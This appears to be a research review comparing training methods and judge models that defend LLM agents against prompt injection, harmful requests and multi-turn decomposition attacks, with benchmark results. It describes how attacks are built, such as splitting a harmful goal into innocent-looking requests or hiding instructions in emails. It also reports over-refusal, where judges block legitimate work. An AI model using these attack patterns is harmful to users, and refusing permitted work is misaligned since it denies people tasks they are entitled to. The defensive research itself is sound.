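After training, Qwen2.5-7B leaked private information in 26% of PrivacyLens trajectories, down from 32%, and its helpfulness rose slightly. Phi-4's leakage rate also fell, from 38% to 32%, but its helpfulness score dropped from 0.87 to 0.76. Its leakage rate hardly changed (0.42 to 0.41) after an adjustment for cases in which the agent didn't go ahead, so Phi-4 probably leaked less because it went ahead less often. GPT-4o judged both the training attempts and these tests, so the agents may have learned some habits that GPT-4o scores highly.

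Accuracy on ordinary tool use did not fall. On BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 21.0% to 28.5%. Agarwal and colleagues also report small gains when a tool or an argument was missing, and a rise from 12.5% to 13.5% on long-context tasks. Each category has 200 tasks, so the long-context gain is only two tasks. Even the largest gain could be due to chance if the two runs are treated as independent samples.

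### The missing in-distribution rate

Agarwal and colleagues report no Agent-SafetyBench results for any model, before or after training, in the main text or appendices, so neither the transfer gap nor the retained gain can be calculated.

For Qwen2.5-7B, indirect injection success fell by 7 points on Agent Security Bench. If training had also cut it by 7 points on the injections in Agent-SafetyBench, the whole gain would have transferred, but if training had cut it by 35 points there, only a fifth would have. Testing on a few hundred Agent-SafetyBench tasks held back from training would have measured that drop. Without this measurement, the results establish that some caution transferred to new tools in one model, but not how much of the gain was lost.

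### Does the safety check cause the improvement?

Agarwal and colleagues trained two more versions of Qwen2.5-7B to find out which parts of MOSAIC matter. One had no separate check, but it could still reason about safety in its plan and use the refusal tool. The other kept the check but was trained with a pointwise reward, in which the judge rates each attempt on its own, instead of pairwise comparisons.

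| | Untrained | No separate check | Pointwise reward | Full MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: harm score | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| AgentHarm: harmful requests refused | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Direct injection success | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Indirect injection success | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Indirect injections refused | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Agent Security Bench: benign tasks completed | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

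Removing MOSAIC's explicit check increased the success rate of direct injections but reduced that of indirect injections from 0.33 to 0.24, the lowest of any version. The version without the check also completed the most benign tasks. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that explicit checks are necessary and that removing them increases attack success, which fits only the direct-injection results.

Full MOSAIC followed 33% of indirect injections and refused in another 61%. In the remaining 6%, it ignored the injection and carried on with the user's task, though it may not always have finished it. For the version without a check, that share was 48%. If one message in the morning's mail contains an injection, an email assistant that refuses abandons all of the mail, while one that ignores the injection can skip that message and still answer the accountant. Both responses prevent the leak, but under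 full MOSAIC an attacker can still stop the assistant's work by sending an email.

The version without a check also had different instructions, and the table doesn't include results for an untrained model with those instructions. Some of that version's resistance may therefore come from the prompt rather than from training.

After training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used the safety check on 0.1% of its turns on AgentHarm. On harmful tasks, its safety checks averaged 88 tokens per turn before training and rounded to zero afterwards. Yet direct injection success on Agent Security Bench fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. The check can't have produced those gains at test time unless the model used it much more on Agent Security Bench than on AgentHarm.

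Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low figure to the model's rigid internal reasoning. The length penalty is another plausible cause. The penalty for a turn of $L$ tokens is $\max(0, (L-400)/400)$, and before training Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote 1,172 tokens per turn on AgentHarm's benign tasks. A turn of that length would lose 1.93 points, and the judge can award at most 3. The model could easily increase its reward by dropping the check and shortening the plan. It might still consider safety within its plan, which would be consistent with its results, but then the separate block isn't what makes its caution generalize to new tools.

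The other two models don't support the claim either. Qwen2.5-7B improved most and checked on 72% of turns, but after training its checks were almost as long on benign tasks as on harmful ones (36 and 37 tokens per turn). Phi-4 learned to check selectively, with 11 tokens on benign tasks and 81 on harmful ones. This is what MOSAIC is supposed to teach, but Phi-4 is the model that became less safe.

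### Comparing attempts or rating them one at a time

Pairwise rewards did better than pointwise rewards on every safety measure in the table. Indirect injections succeeded slightly more often against the model trained with pointwise rewards than against the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because a single score can't distinguish an agent that refuses immediately from one that stops only after opening a sensitive file, whereas a judge that sees both attempts will prefer the early refusal.

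This explanation is incomplete. The instructions for their pointwise judge allow only two verdicts, "appropriate" and "inappropriate", and require the agent to refuse harmful tasks straight away. A judge following them would accept the early refusal and reject the late one, so two verdicts are enough to separate this pair. They can't separate attempts that are all good or all bad, even when some are better than others. Every attempt in the group then gets the same score, and the model learns nothing about safety from it. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of an "appropriate" verdict, this would happen in 41% of groups of four. Pairwise comparison still ranks the attempts in such groups, unless the judge declares them all equal.

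The experiment therefore compares a ranking with a two-valued score. A score from 0 to 10 could also rank two bad attempts, but Agarwal and colleagues did not try one, so their evidence does not show that pairwise preferences are "required". Pairwise judging is also noisy. In one training run, GPT-4o chose the first trajectory in about 60% of comparisons. Random ordering prevents this bias from favouring any kind of behaviour on average, but the bias still makes individual rewards less reliable.

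### RUBAS: a checklist for each task

RUBAS, from Tsinghua University and Huawei, uses a graded score for each attempt. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, had GPT-5.1 write a checklist for every training task, with yes-or-no criteria under four headings:

- Tool-use safety: whether the agent called the right tools, in a permitted order, and avoided forbidden ones.
- Argument safety: whether the inputs to those tools contained private data or values outside safe limits.
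- Response safety: whether the final reply was acceptable, including whether the agent refused when it should have.
- Helpfulness: whether it completed a legitimate task.

Ordinary code checks every criterion except refusal, which a separate model detects. Each heading is scored from −1 to 1, and the reward is a weighted average of these scores. For legitimate tasks that involve sensitive data, the weights are 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 2.5, in the order above.

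Suppose the email assistant leaks the contracts and answers the accountant correctly. If it meets half of the tool-use criteria, none of the argument criteria and all of the others, its reward is (0 − 2 + 1.5 + 2.5)/8.5 = 0.24. An assistant that leaks nothing but never answers gets (2.5 + 2 + 1.5 − 2.5)/8.5 = 0.41, and one that does everything right gets 1. The simple reward that subtracts 1 for a leak gives the first two assistants the same score. RUBAS gives them different scores because its criteria evaluate individual calls, but GRPO then applies the combined score to every step, as in MOSAIC.

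The training set has 2,353 synthetic tasks (2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign) that use 805 tools. Loye and colleagues took 565 of the tool names from Agent-SafetyBench and 112 from InjecAgent, and had new descriptions and code written for those tools. They also test on both benchmarks but did not train on the prompts of either, so the test tasks are new to the model but many of the tool names are not. They took no tool names from AgentHarm or Agent Security Bench, although their list of risks draws partly on AgentHarm.

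The table gives results before and after training, in percent. Lower is better except on BFCL. GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 61.1 → 16.3 | 59.3 → 21.0 | 54.7 → 40.4 |
| InjecAgent | 5.5 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 |
| AgentHarm | 52.9 → 0.0 | 57.8 → 0.0 | 23.6 → 2.5 |
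| Agent Security Bench, direct injection | 91.3 → 47.3 | 99.0 → 78.0 | 69.5 → 69.8 |
| BFCL accuracy | 83.7 → 79.5 | 85.3 → 82.5 | 68.4 → 71.0 |

Loye and colleagues don't report a harmful-action rate on their own held-out tasks, so the true transfer gap can't be calculated here either. The closest substitute for a test on tasks like those used in training is Agent-SafetyBench. In percentage points, Qwen3-8B's gain on direct injections was 98% as large as its gain on Agent-SafetyBench, and Qwen3-14B's was 55% as large. GLM-4.7-Flash had no gain on direct injections. These comparisons are rough because the two benchmarks measure different things. If the gains are measured as proportional changes instead, even Qwen3-8B's gain on direct injections is only about two thirds as large as its gain on Agent-SafetyBench.

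The results on AgentHarm look like complete transfer, and its tools were new, but the decision was familiar from training. In 85% of the training tasks, the agent faced something harmful, and the right response was usually to refuse, as it is on AgentHarm. InjecAgent leaves little room for improvement because the untrained models already followed few of its injections.

### What the finer score adds

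Loye and colleagues also trained the models with a simple rule, adapted from Sha and colleagues, that checks only whether the agent refused and which tools it called. Averaged over the four safety benchmarks, this rule cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 52.7% to 24.2%, and RUBAS cut it to 15.9%. For Qwen3-14B, the average was 26.4% with the rule and 24.8% with RUBAS, and on direct injections the rule did as well as the full checklist. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on fine-grained scoring. But GLM-4.7-Flash stopped making usable tool calls when trained with the rule, while it kept working when trained with RUBAS.

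Supervised training did much worse. Loye and colleagues trained three models to imitate safe trajectories generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the attack success rate on InjecAgent's indirect injections rose in all three, from 5.5% to 21.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 0.4% to 36.0% in GLM-4.7-Flash. The same training made Qwen3-8B safer on the other three benchmarks. An agent can evidently learn to decline bad requests from users while becoming more likely to follow instructions in tool results.

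They then removed one heading at a time from the checklist used to train Qwen3-8B. Without response safety, the average safety score (100% minus the average risk) fell by 12.0 points, and without tool-use safety it fell by 5.7. Without argument safety it rose by 6.2 points, but BFCL accuracy fell by 3.8. Without helpfulness, BFCL accuracy fell by 2.1 points and safety improved slightly. Scoring the final reply therefore contributed more to safety than scoring the tool calls. One reason may be that response safety includes the criterion requiring refusal, so removing that heading also removes the most direct reward for refusing.

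One of their case studies shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent acted safely because it understood the risk. A user asks an agent to free up space on a phone. Agents trained with the simple rule or by imitation delete a banking app, while the RUBAS agent asks which apps to remove. The RUBAS agent's written reasoning doesn't mention risk, though Loye and colleagues describe its response as detecting the risk. The agent wrote that no function can check the size of the apps, but the search tool that the other agents used returns their sizes.

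## Training on file-system tools and testing on eight other tool sets

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer than the MOSAIC and RUBAS studies to measuring a transfer gap. It trains a defence called ReDiR on tasks with file-system tools, then measures attack success in that domain and eight others. The training is supervised, with a single safe action to imitate in each trajectory and no reward.

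### Harmful goals spread over several requests

Here the attacker is the user, who splits a harmful goal into several requests that each look routine. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an office assistant to find a strategy document, then look up an outside contact, then email the document to that contact. Only the combination of requests leaks a confidential plan, so an agent that judges each request on its own has little reason to stop.

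The attacks in the ReDiR experiment come from MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of 365 tasks from *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Li, Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite harmful single-request tasks as sequences averaging 3.19 user messages. About 70% of the sequences hide the harmful content behind an extra layer, such as an innocent-looking name, and the rest break it into parts. The rewriting raised the attack success rate by an average of 16 percentage points across six large models. The resulting rates ranged from 51% for GPT-5.2 to 89% for DeepSeek-v3.2. A "turn" in this benchmark is one user message and everything the agent does in response, so it can contain several steps.

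### Learning to refuse from the model's own refusals

ReDiR exploits the fact that a model may refuse a goal that a user states openly and still carry it out when it arrives in pieces. Dai and colleagues built the training data and the defence as follows:

1. They ran the split-up attacks on the agent and saved each history just after the last user message, before the agent responded. They discarded histories in which the harm had already happened.
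2. They gave the same model the whole goal in one plain request, with the same tools and instructions, and sampled eight responses per task. They kept only responses that refused and ended the task with the agent's standard "finish" action.
3. They trained an encoder to make the model give that refusal when it sees the split-up history instead of the plain request.

The encoder is a copy of the same language model with a small number of extra trainable weights. It reads the history followed by eight learned placeholder vectors, and its internal states at those eight positions become a summary, $Z$. The original model, whose weights never change, then receives the history $X$ with the summary appended:

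$$p(y \mid \text{history}) = f_\theta([X;\, Z]) .$$

Training raises the probability of the refusal $y$. A second term in the objective, with three times the weight, penalises any change in the model's token probabilities on 20 benign examples. While the agent runs, the encoder recomputes $Z$ before every action.

The final training set had only 36 safety examples, from 21 tasks. For 27 of the 55 source tasks, none of the eight responses to the plain request passed the checks, so ReDiR had no safe action to train on. The method can therefore teach a model to apply its existing caution to disguised requests, but not to be cautious where it wasn't already. All 36 targets end the task, so the agent gets no practice in choosing a safer tool, which Yang and colleagues tried to teach with a penalty for administrator tools.

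### Two rival defences under the same limits

Dai and colleagues let every defence use the same 55 of the 70 file-system tasks, then tested each one unchanged on 295 tasks in the other domains. They used three small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

The stronger rival is MAGE, which Wang and colleagues have since renamed ShadowMem. A separate small model keeps notes on security-relevant facts, and the same model, acting as a judge, reads the notes and approves or blocks each action before the agent executes it. MAGE does use a per-step reward, though it trains the judge rather than the agent. A correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. The notes $m_t$ written at step $t$ earn

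$$R(m_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict } k \text{ is correct}] ,$$

with $\gamma$ below 1, plus small penalties for length and formatting. A note that a file is confidential thus earns credit if the judge correctly blocks an email two steps later.

The other rival, ToolShield from Li and colleagues, involves no training. The agent reads a new tool's documentation, tries risky uses in a sandbox, and adds what it learns to its instructions.

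The table gives attack success rates in percent, in the order no defence / MAGE / ReDiR.

| Domain (tasks) | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system (70) | 75.7 / 46.4 / 2.9 | 78.6 / 38.6 / 0.0 | 75.7 / 37.1 / 12.9 |
| Notion (15) | 53.3 / 33.3 / 0.0 | 40.0 / 20.0 / 0.0 | 53.3 / 33.3 / 6.7 |
| Terminal (70) | 65.7 / 15.7 / 5.7 | 57.1 / 17.1 / 0.0 | 54.3 / 15.7 / 11.4 |
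| Postgres (70) | 32.9 / 5.7 / 7.1 | 44.3 / 1.4 / 0.0 | 58.6 / 10.0 / 5.7 |
| GitLab (20) | 85.0 / 40.0 / 5.0 | 35.0 / 25.0 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 25.0 / 5.0 |
| OwnCloud (20) | 100.0 / 35.0 / 10.0 | 35.0 / 10.0 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 10.0 / 0.0 |
| Reddit (40) | 60.0 / 40.0 / 7.5 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 57.5 / 2.5 |
| Shopping (30) | 53.3 / 33.3 / 6.7 | 30.0 / 20.0 / 0.0 | 83.3 / 76.7 / 13.3 |
| Shopping Admin (30) | 66.7 / 46.7 / 3.3 | 16.7 / 6.7 / 0.0 | 80.0 / 76.7 / 3.3 |
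| All eight new domains (295) | 59.0 / 25.4 / 6.1 | 41.0 / 15.9 / 0.0 | 63.4 / 33.6 / 6.8 |

ReDiR had the lowest attack success rate in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and new domain. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B on Postgres, where MAGE did slightly better. ReDiR's worst result was on Shopping with Gemma-4-E4B, where four of 30 attacks (13.3%) succeeded. With ToolShield, between 26.1% and 51.9% of attacks on the new domains succeeded.

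The eight domains cover only four new sets of tools, because five of the domains (GitLab, OwnCloud, Reddit and the two shopping domains) are websites that the agent operates through the same browser tool.

Terminal and Postgres weren't fully held out either, because Dai and colleagues used tasks from both when they compared settings for ReDiR. The success rate on 30 attacks ranged from 0% to 43.3%, depending on how training weighted the first words of the refusal. But this doesn't explain the result, because ReDiR's attack success rate without those two domains is 5.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.0% for Ministral-3-8B and 5.2% for Gemma-4-E4B.

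The rival defences MAGE and ToolShield worked under worse conditions than their designers intended. Wang and colleagues trained MAGE on 276 tasks for attacks of this kind, five times as many as it had here, and it cut attack success from 100% to 8.3% in their own test. ToolShield is designed to explore each new tool, but this experiment didn't allow that. It took 1.88 GPU-hours on the file-system tools, against 38.14 for ReDiR, so if each of the other four tool sets took as long, its total would still be only about 9.4. The experiment fairly compares defences that get no access to the new tools, but it doesn't show which is best for a developer who can spend an hour or two on each tool.

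### The transfer gap is small for all three defences

With ReDiR, the attack success rate was 3.2 points higher in the new domains than on the file-system tasks for Qwen3.5-9B, the same for Ministral-3-8B, and 6.1 points lower for Gemma-4-E4B.

The file-system rate is a poor baseline, however, because it mixes the 55 source tasks with 15 unseen ones and Dai and colleagues don't separate them. Nine of the 70 attacks succeeded against Gemma-4-E4B. If all nine were on unseen tasks, the attack success rate on those tasks would be 60% and the gap −53 points. If none were, the rate would be 0% and the gap +7 points.

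MAGE's gaps are −21.0, −22.7 and −3.5 points, so by this measure it transfers better than ReDiR for two of the three models. This is partly because the undefended agents were also safer in the new domains. To account for this, the next table gives the proportion of successful attacks that each defence prevented, first on file-system tasks and then on the new domains.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
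|---|---|---|---|
| ReDiR | 96% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 83% → 89% |
| MAGE | 39% → 57% | 51% → 61% | 51% → 47% |
| ToolShield | 12% → 12% | 31% → 36% | 25% → 22% |

All three defences worked about as well on the eight other tool sets as on file-system tasks, or better. ReDiR was far more effective than the other two, but its lead was about as large on the file-system tools, so the experiment provides no evidence that it generalizes better.

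### Does a signal without tool names explain the transfer?

Dai and colleagues argue that ReDiR transfers because its summary represents accumulated risk, while the base model handles tool names and formats. This is plausible, since ReDiR learned to end the task, which is the same action in every domain. But ToolShield and MAGE also transferred, even though ToolShield's lessons were about file-system tools and MAGE's judge examines the tool calls themselves. A simpler explanation for all three is that the domains have something in common.

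The training and test tool sets share an attack pattern, because one model wrote the sequences for every domain from one list of techniques. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attackers who persist and change tactics, points out that these sequences are fixed in advance and don't respond to what the agent says. An encoder could learn to recognise the style of the sequences and would then do well on any tools. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing ToolShield on sequences written by human experts, where it cut attack success from 93% to 18%. ReDiR has not been tested on human-written sequences.

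Timing data make this worry more concrete for Ministral-3-8B. With ReDiR, the agent took 4.31 seconds per action and 4.4 seconds per attack, or about one action per attack, compared with about eleven without a defence. It seems to have refused the first message in nearly every attack, even though the benchmark is designed so that early messages look harmless. At that point, there was hardly any risk spread across messages for the agent to piece together. The 0.0% may come from recognising the benchmark's style or from a low threshold for refusing this kind of request. Qwen3.5-9B took about four actions per attack, which fits the intended mechanism better.

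Dai and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 56 examples, which would show whether the injected summary matters. They did vary which model wrote the refusals that Qwen3.5-9B learned from, and this affected transfer. The table shows how often the agent stopped safely right after the last user message.

| Source of the refusals | Histories used in training | Held-out tasks |
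|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.8% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8% | 67.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 66.3% | 55.7% |

With the same tasks and method, refusals from Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked equally well on the training histories but differed by 12.5 points on held-out tasks. Dai and colleagues think this is because a model can more easily reproduce refusals in its own style.

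The results also may not carry over to stronger agents. Small models fail to carry out many attacks because they aren't capable enough. On Shopping Admin, undefended Ministral-3-8B carried out 16.7% of the attacks, stopped safely in another 16.7%, and did neither in the remaining two thirds. A more capable model would complete more of them, so a defence would have more to prevent. ReDiR also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it.

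### Benign tasks and a different kind of attack

An agent that refuses the first message of nearly every attack might also refuse legitimate work. Dai and colleagues tested for this with 50 benign tasks, 20 on the file system and 10 each on Postgres, Terminal and Notion. ReDiR refused none, while MAGE wrongly refused three on Postgres and two on Terminal. Because only 30 of the tasks used new tools, ReDiR's true refusal rate on those tools could still be as high as about 10%. None of the benign tasks used the five websites, and Dai and colleagues don't report which of the three models performed the tasks.

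AgentDojo, a benchmark of injections hidden in tool results, tests ReDiR on a different attack as well as different tools. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the share of benign tasks completed, both in percent.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.7 / 83.5 | 17.1 / 56.7 | 4.1 / 27.8 |
| ToolShield | 15.5 / 80.4 | 13.7 / 41.2 | 4.7 / 29.9 |
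| MAGE | 1.2 / 69.1 | 1.1 / 48.5 | 0.5 / 20.6 |
| ReDiR | 13.1 / 88.7 | 11.8 / 54.5 | 3.5 / 26.7 |

ReDiR prevented 37% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Qwen3.5-9B, 31% on Ministral-3-8B and 15% on Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 89–100% in the new domains of MT-AgentRisk. Because it did much worse against a new kind of attack than with new tools, much of its success with new tools is probably due to the attack pattern shared by its training and the MT-AgentRisk tests. The agents remained useful, as the share of benign tasks they completed fell by at most 2.2 points and rose for Qwen3.5-9B.

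MAGE, trained on the same 55 tasks, prevented 88–94% of the successful injections. Its notes include what the user asked for, and Wang and colleagues point out that an injection can't alter that record because the injection arrives in a tool result. Any action that departs from the user's request then stands out. When they removed the user's intent from the notes in their own injection test, attack success rose from 0.7% to 7.5%. ReDiR's safety examples contained only malicious users, so its encoder wasn't trained to tell an innocent request from a hostile tool result. But MAGE also blocked legitimate work. On AgentDojo, Qwen3.5-9B completed 69.1% of benign tasks with MAGE and 83.5% without it, so some of MAGE's resistance to injections comes from blocking too much.

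## Safety judges trained to assess each tool call

Safety judges receive the most direct per-step supervision in this literature. For each training example, trainers give the judge a history and one proposed tool call, then compare its verdict with a label for that call. Each verdict concerns only one call, so trainers don't have to divide a reward among many steps.

Besides checking calls while an agent runs, a judge could supply step-level rewards for training the agent, though none of the five studies below used one that way. The agent would then learn the judge's errors. For example, if the judge flagged half of all safe calls to unfamiliar tools, the agent would learn to avoid legitimate work with those tools.

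A judge can remain accurate on new tools without the agent becoming more cautious. These studies do not change the agent's weights, so a lower attack success rate in a new environment is evidence about the judge. Without the judge, the agent is as easy to attack as before.

### TS-Guard: three questions about each call

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a judge called TS-Guard from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call, writes a short analysis, and makes three predictions: whether the request is harmful ($h$), whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party ($v$), and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe ($y$). Each wrong prediction costs a third of the reward:

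$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbb{1}[\hat h \neq h^*] - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbb{1}[\hat v \neq v^*] - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbb{1}[\hat y \neq y^*] ,$$

where hats mark the judge's predictions and stars mark the labels.

When the email assistant is about to forward the contracts, the judge should predict that the accountant's request is harmless, that the call is linked to an attack, and that the call is unsafe. A judge that is wrong only about the request gets a reward of 2/3. So does a judge that is wrong only about the call's safety, although only this second mistake allows the contracts to be sent. Even so, Mou and colleagues found that rewarding all three predictions gave better detection and fewer false alarms than rewarding the safety rating alone.

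The training set has 2,193 labelled steps, 673 from AgentAlign (the refusal-training data mentioned earlier) and 1,520 from three of the ten domains in Agent Security Bench. It includes no steps from AgentDojo, AgentHarm or the other seven Agent Security Bench domains, though those seven share an attack style with the three used in training.

The table compares TS-Guard with the model it started from. Controversial steps count as unsafe. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and step counts.

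| Test steps | Unsafe steps caught: before → after | Safe steps flagged: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, seven new domains (5,237) | 84% → 94% | 78% → 4% |
| AgentDojo (1,220) | 99% → 89% | 78% → 7% |
| AgentHarm (731) | 90% → 97% | 88% → 46% |

The untrained model flagged nearly everything, so training mostly taught it what to let through. TS-Guard's drop in false alarms was 96% as large on AgentDojo as on Agent Security Bench, but only 57% as large on AgentHarm. It still flagged nearly half of the safe steps in AgentHarm, possibly because once it has marked a request as harmful, it also flags the harmless steps that lead up to the harm.

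### What the 65% reduction measures

Mou and colleagues then connected the judge to two agents, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B. Their method, TS-Flow, gives the agent the judge's analysis before a flagged call executes, so the agent can choose a different action. They compared TS-Flow with LlamaFirewall, an existing framework that ends the run when it detects an attack, and used TS-Guard as LlamaFirewall's checker. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the share of user tasks completed, in percent.

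| Agent and test | No judge | Run ended on detection | Judge's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2 / 26.9 | 1.0 / 20.8 | 1.2 / 42.8 |
| GPT-4o, indirect injections in Agent Security Bench | 80.0 / 48.0 | 5.5 / 46.6 | 6.2 / 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6 / 42.6 | 1.1 / 36.5 | 1.8 / 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, indirect injections in Agent Security Bench | 86.5 / 52.3 | 6.5 / 50.0 | 7.0 / 58.1 |

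The paper's main claim is that feedback reduces harmful tool calls by 65% on average. This matches the average fall in attack success of 64.6 percentage points across six comparisons, which cover two agents on AgentDojo and on the direct and indirect injections in Agent Security Bench. The proportional falls are larger, between 90% and 98%. The paper also claims that benign task completion improves by about 10%, but the average gain over the same six comparisons is 6.8 points.

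These results depend on both the judge and the agent's ability to use its advice. When Qwen2.5-14B received only the safety rating, 26.0% of indirect injections succeeded, compared with 7.0% when it received the full analysis. An agent that ignores or misreads the analysis would gain less from the same judge, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take in the feedback.

On AgentHarm, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 62.5% to 94.3%. But this test used only malicious tasks, so it couldn't show whether TS-Guard's many false alarms on that benchmark would disrupt legitimate tasks.

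### StepGuard: extra weight on the less accurate class

Judges often either block too many safe calls or miss too many unsafe ones. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this bias through both the training data and the reward.

Their software generates four synthetic trajectories for each scenario. For the email assistant, one would forward the contracts, a second would decline, and a third would recognise the trick and go on to answer the accountant. These three share the same history up to the risky step, so the judge can't separate them without looking at the action. The fourth is an unrelated task that uses the same tools legitimately, so the judge can't treat the forwarding tool as a sign of danger. Adding these legitimate uses raised the F1 score on AgentHarm steps from 69.2 to 75.2. F1 combines the share of unsafe steps caught with the share of flags that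 are correct.

Zheng and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate 3,000 written judgements. They then used a version of GRPO in which a correct safety label earns 0.5 and a correct risk category earns another 0.5, but only if the label is right. In each batch they measure the accuracy gap $\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{safe}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{unsafe}}$ and multiply the advantages by

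$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(-\Delta, 0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(\Delta, 0) .$$

The full method also ignores small gaps, caps large ones, and corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. After the imitation stage, the judge correctly classified 69.3% of safe cases and 91.1% of unsafe ones, so $\Delta = -0.218$. With a hypothetical $\lambda$ of 2, safe examples would count 1.44 times as much as before, and unsafe examples would keep the same weight.

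The last column below is Youden's J, the percentage of unsafe cases flagged minus the percentage of safe cases flagged. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 100 for a perfect one.

| Training | Safe cases passed | Unsafe cases caught | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 60.4 |
| Imitation, then ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 63.6 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with fixed class weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 62.9 |
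| Imitation, then balanced GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 64.8 |

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the balancing mostly made the judge more permissive. The share of safe cases it passed rose by 3.1 percentage points, and the share of unsafe cases it caught fell by 1.9 points. This still helped the agent on AgentDojo, where task completion rose from 85.3% to 90.7% and attack success rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

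All the training data that Zheng and colleagues describe are synthetic, so none came from AgentDojo, AgentHarm, R-Judge, ASSEBench or AgentDyn (a newer benchmark of injections in changing environments). R-Judge and ASSEBench are collections of recorded trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. ATBench, another such collection, was only partly new, because the generator of the training data samples tools and risk types the way ATBench does.

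Training raised accuracy from 70.0% to 89.2% on R-Judge and from 86.6% to 95.7% on AgentDojo steps, but only from 72.1% to 73.8% on AgentHarm steps. With StepGuard in place, average attack success on AgentDojo and AgentDyn fell by 77.3%, while task completion fell by 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, the score for malicious tasks fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of benign tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

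### Risks that the judge had not trained on

Zheng and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled transfer test for a judge. They trained one version with supervised learning alone, using only examples of malicious users and indirect injections, then tested it on ATBench's six other sources of risk. The table shows accuracy.

| | Two sources used in training | Six other sources |
|---|---|---|
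| Untrained model | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Trained on two sources | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| Trained on all eight | 82.2% | 76.8% |

The two-source judge gained 30.2 points on familiar risks and 25.3 on unfamiliar ones, or 84% as much. The eight-source judge did better even on the first two risks. Zheng and colleagues kept the training set the same size, so the eight-source judge was presumably trained on fewer examples of each risk, which suggests that variety helped more than additional examples of the same risks.

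But only the source of the risk was new in this test, while the tools and trajectory style stayed close to the training data. TS-Guard, whose first two predictions cover the same two risks, reached only 56.6% accuracy when Zheng and colleagues ran it on ATBench. Since StepGuard could handle the other six risks without training on them, a narrow list of risks doesn't fully explain TS-Guard's low accuracy. Unfamiliar tools and trajectories are a more likely cause, though the two judges also differ in their starting model and output format.

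### StepSafe: learning when to intervene

TS-Guard and StepGuard learn to detect unsafe calls. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also trains its judge to intervene at the right time. The judge can let a call proceed, pause to ask the user, or stop the agent.

For each unsafe trajectory, a language model marks the first step where the risk is visible ($s$), the step that breaks a rule ($b$), and the last step where stopping still prevents the harm ($h$). The intervention window runs from $s$ to $h$, and the reward depends on the position within it.

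| Position of the step | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the risk is visible, or in a safe trajectory | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no rule broken yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Breaks the rule, but harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the violation, before the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the email assistant reads the hidden instruction, copies the contracts into a draft, and then sends it. At the copying step the best response is to ask the user, and at the sending step only stopping earns a reward.

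The advantage of response $i$ is its score minus the average score of the other responses to the same history. If the judge's four answers at the copying step are two "continue", one "ask" and one "stop", the advantages are −1.17 for each "continue", +1.50 for "ask" and +0.83 for "stop". Later mistakes don't affect these numbers. Gu and colleagues also give safe steps and intervention steps equal total weight, since most steps in a trajectory are routine.

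The judge also learns from a second training signal, provided by a copy of itself that is given the labels and acts as teacher. On safe steps, the teacher also receives rules that the judge has written about its own past false alarms. The developers keep a rule only if it leads the judge to mark as safe at least half of the false alarms it was based on and none of the matched real violations.

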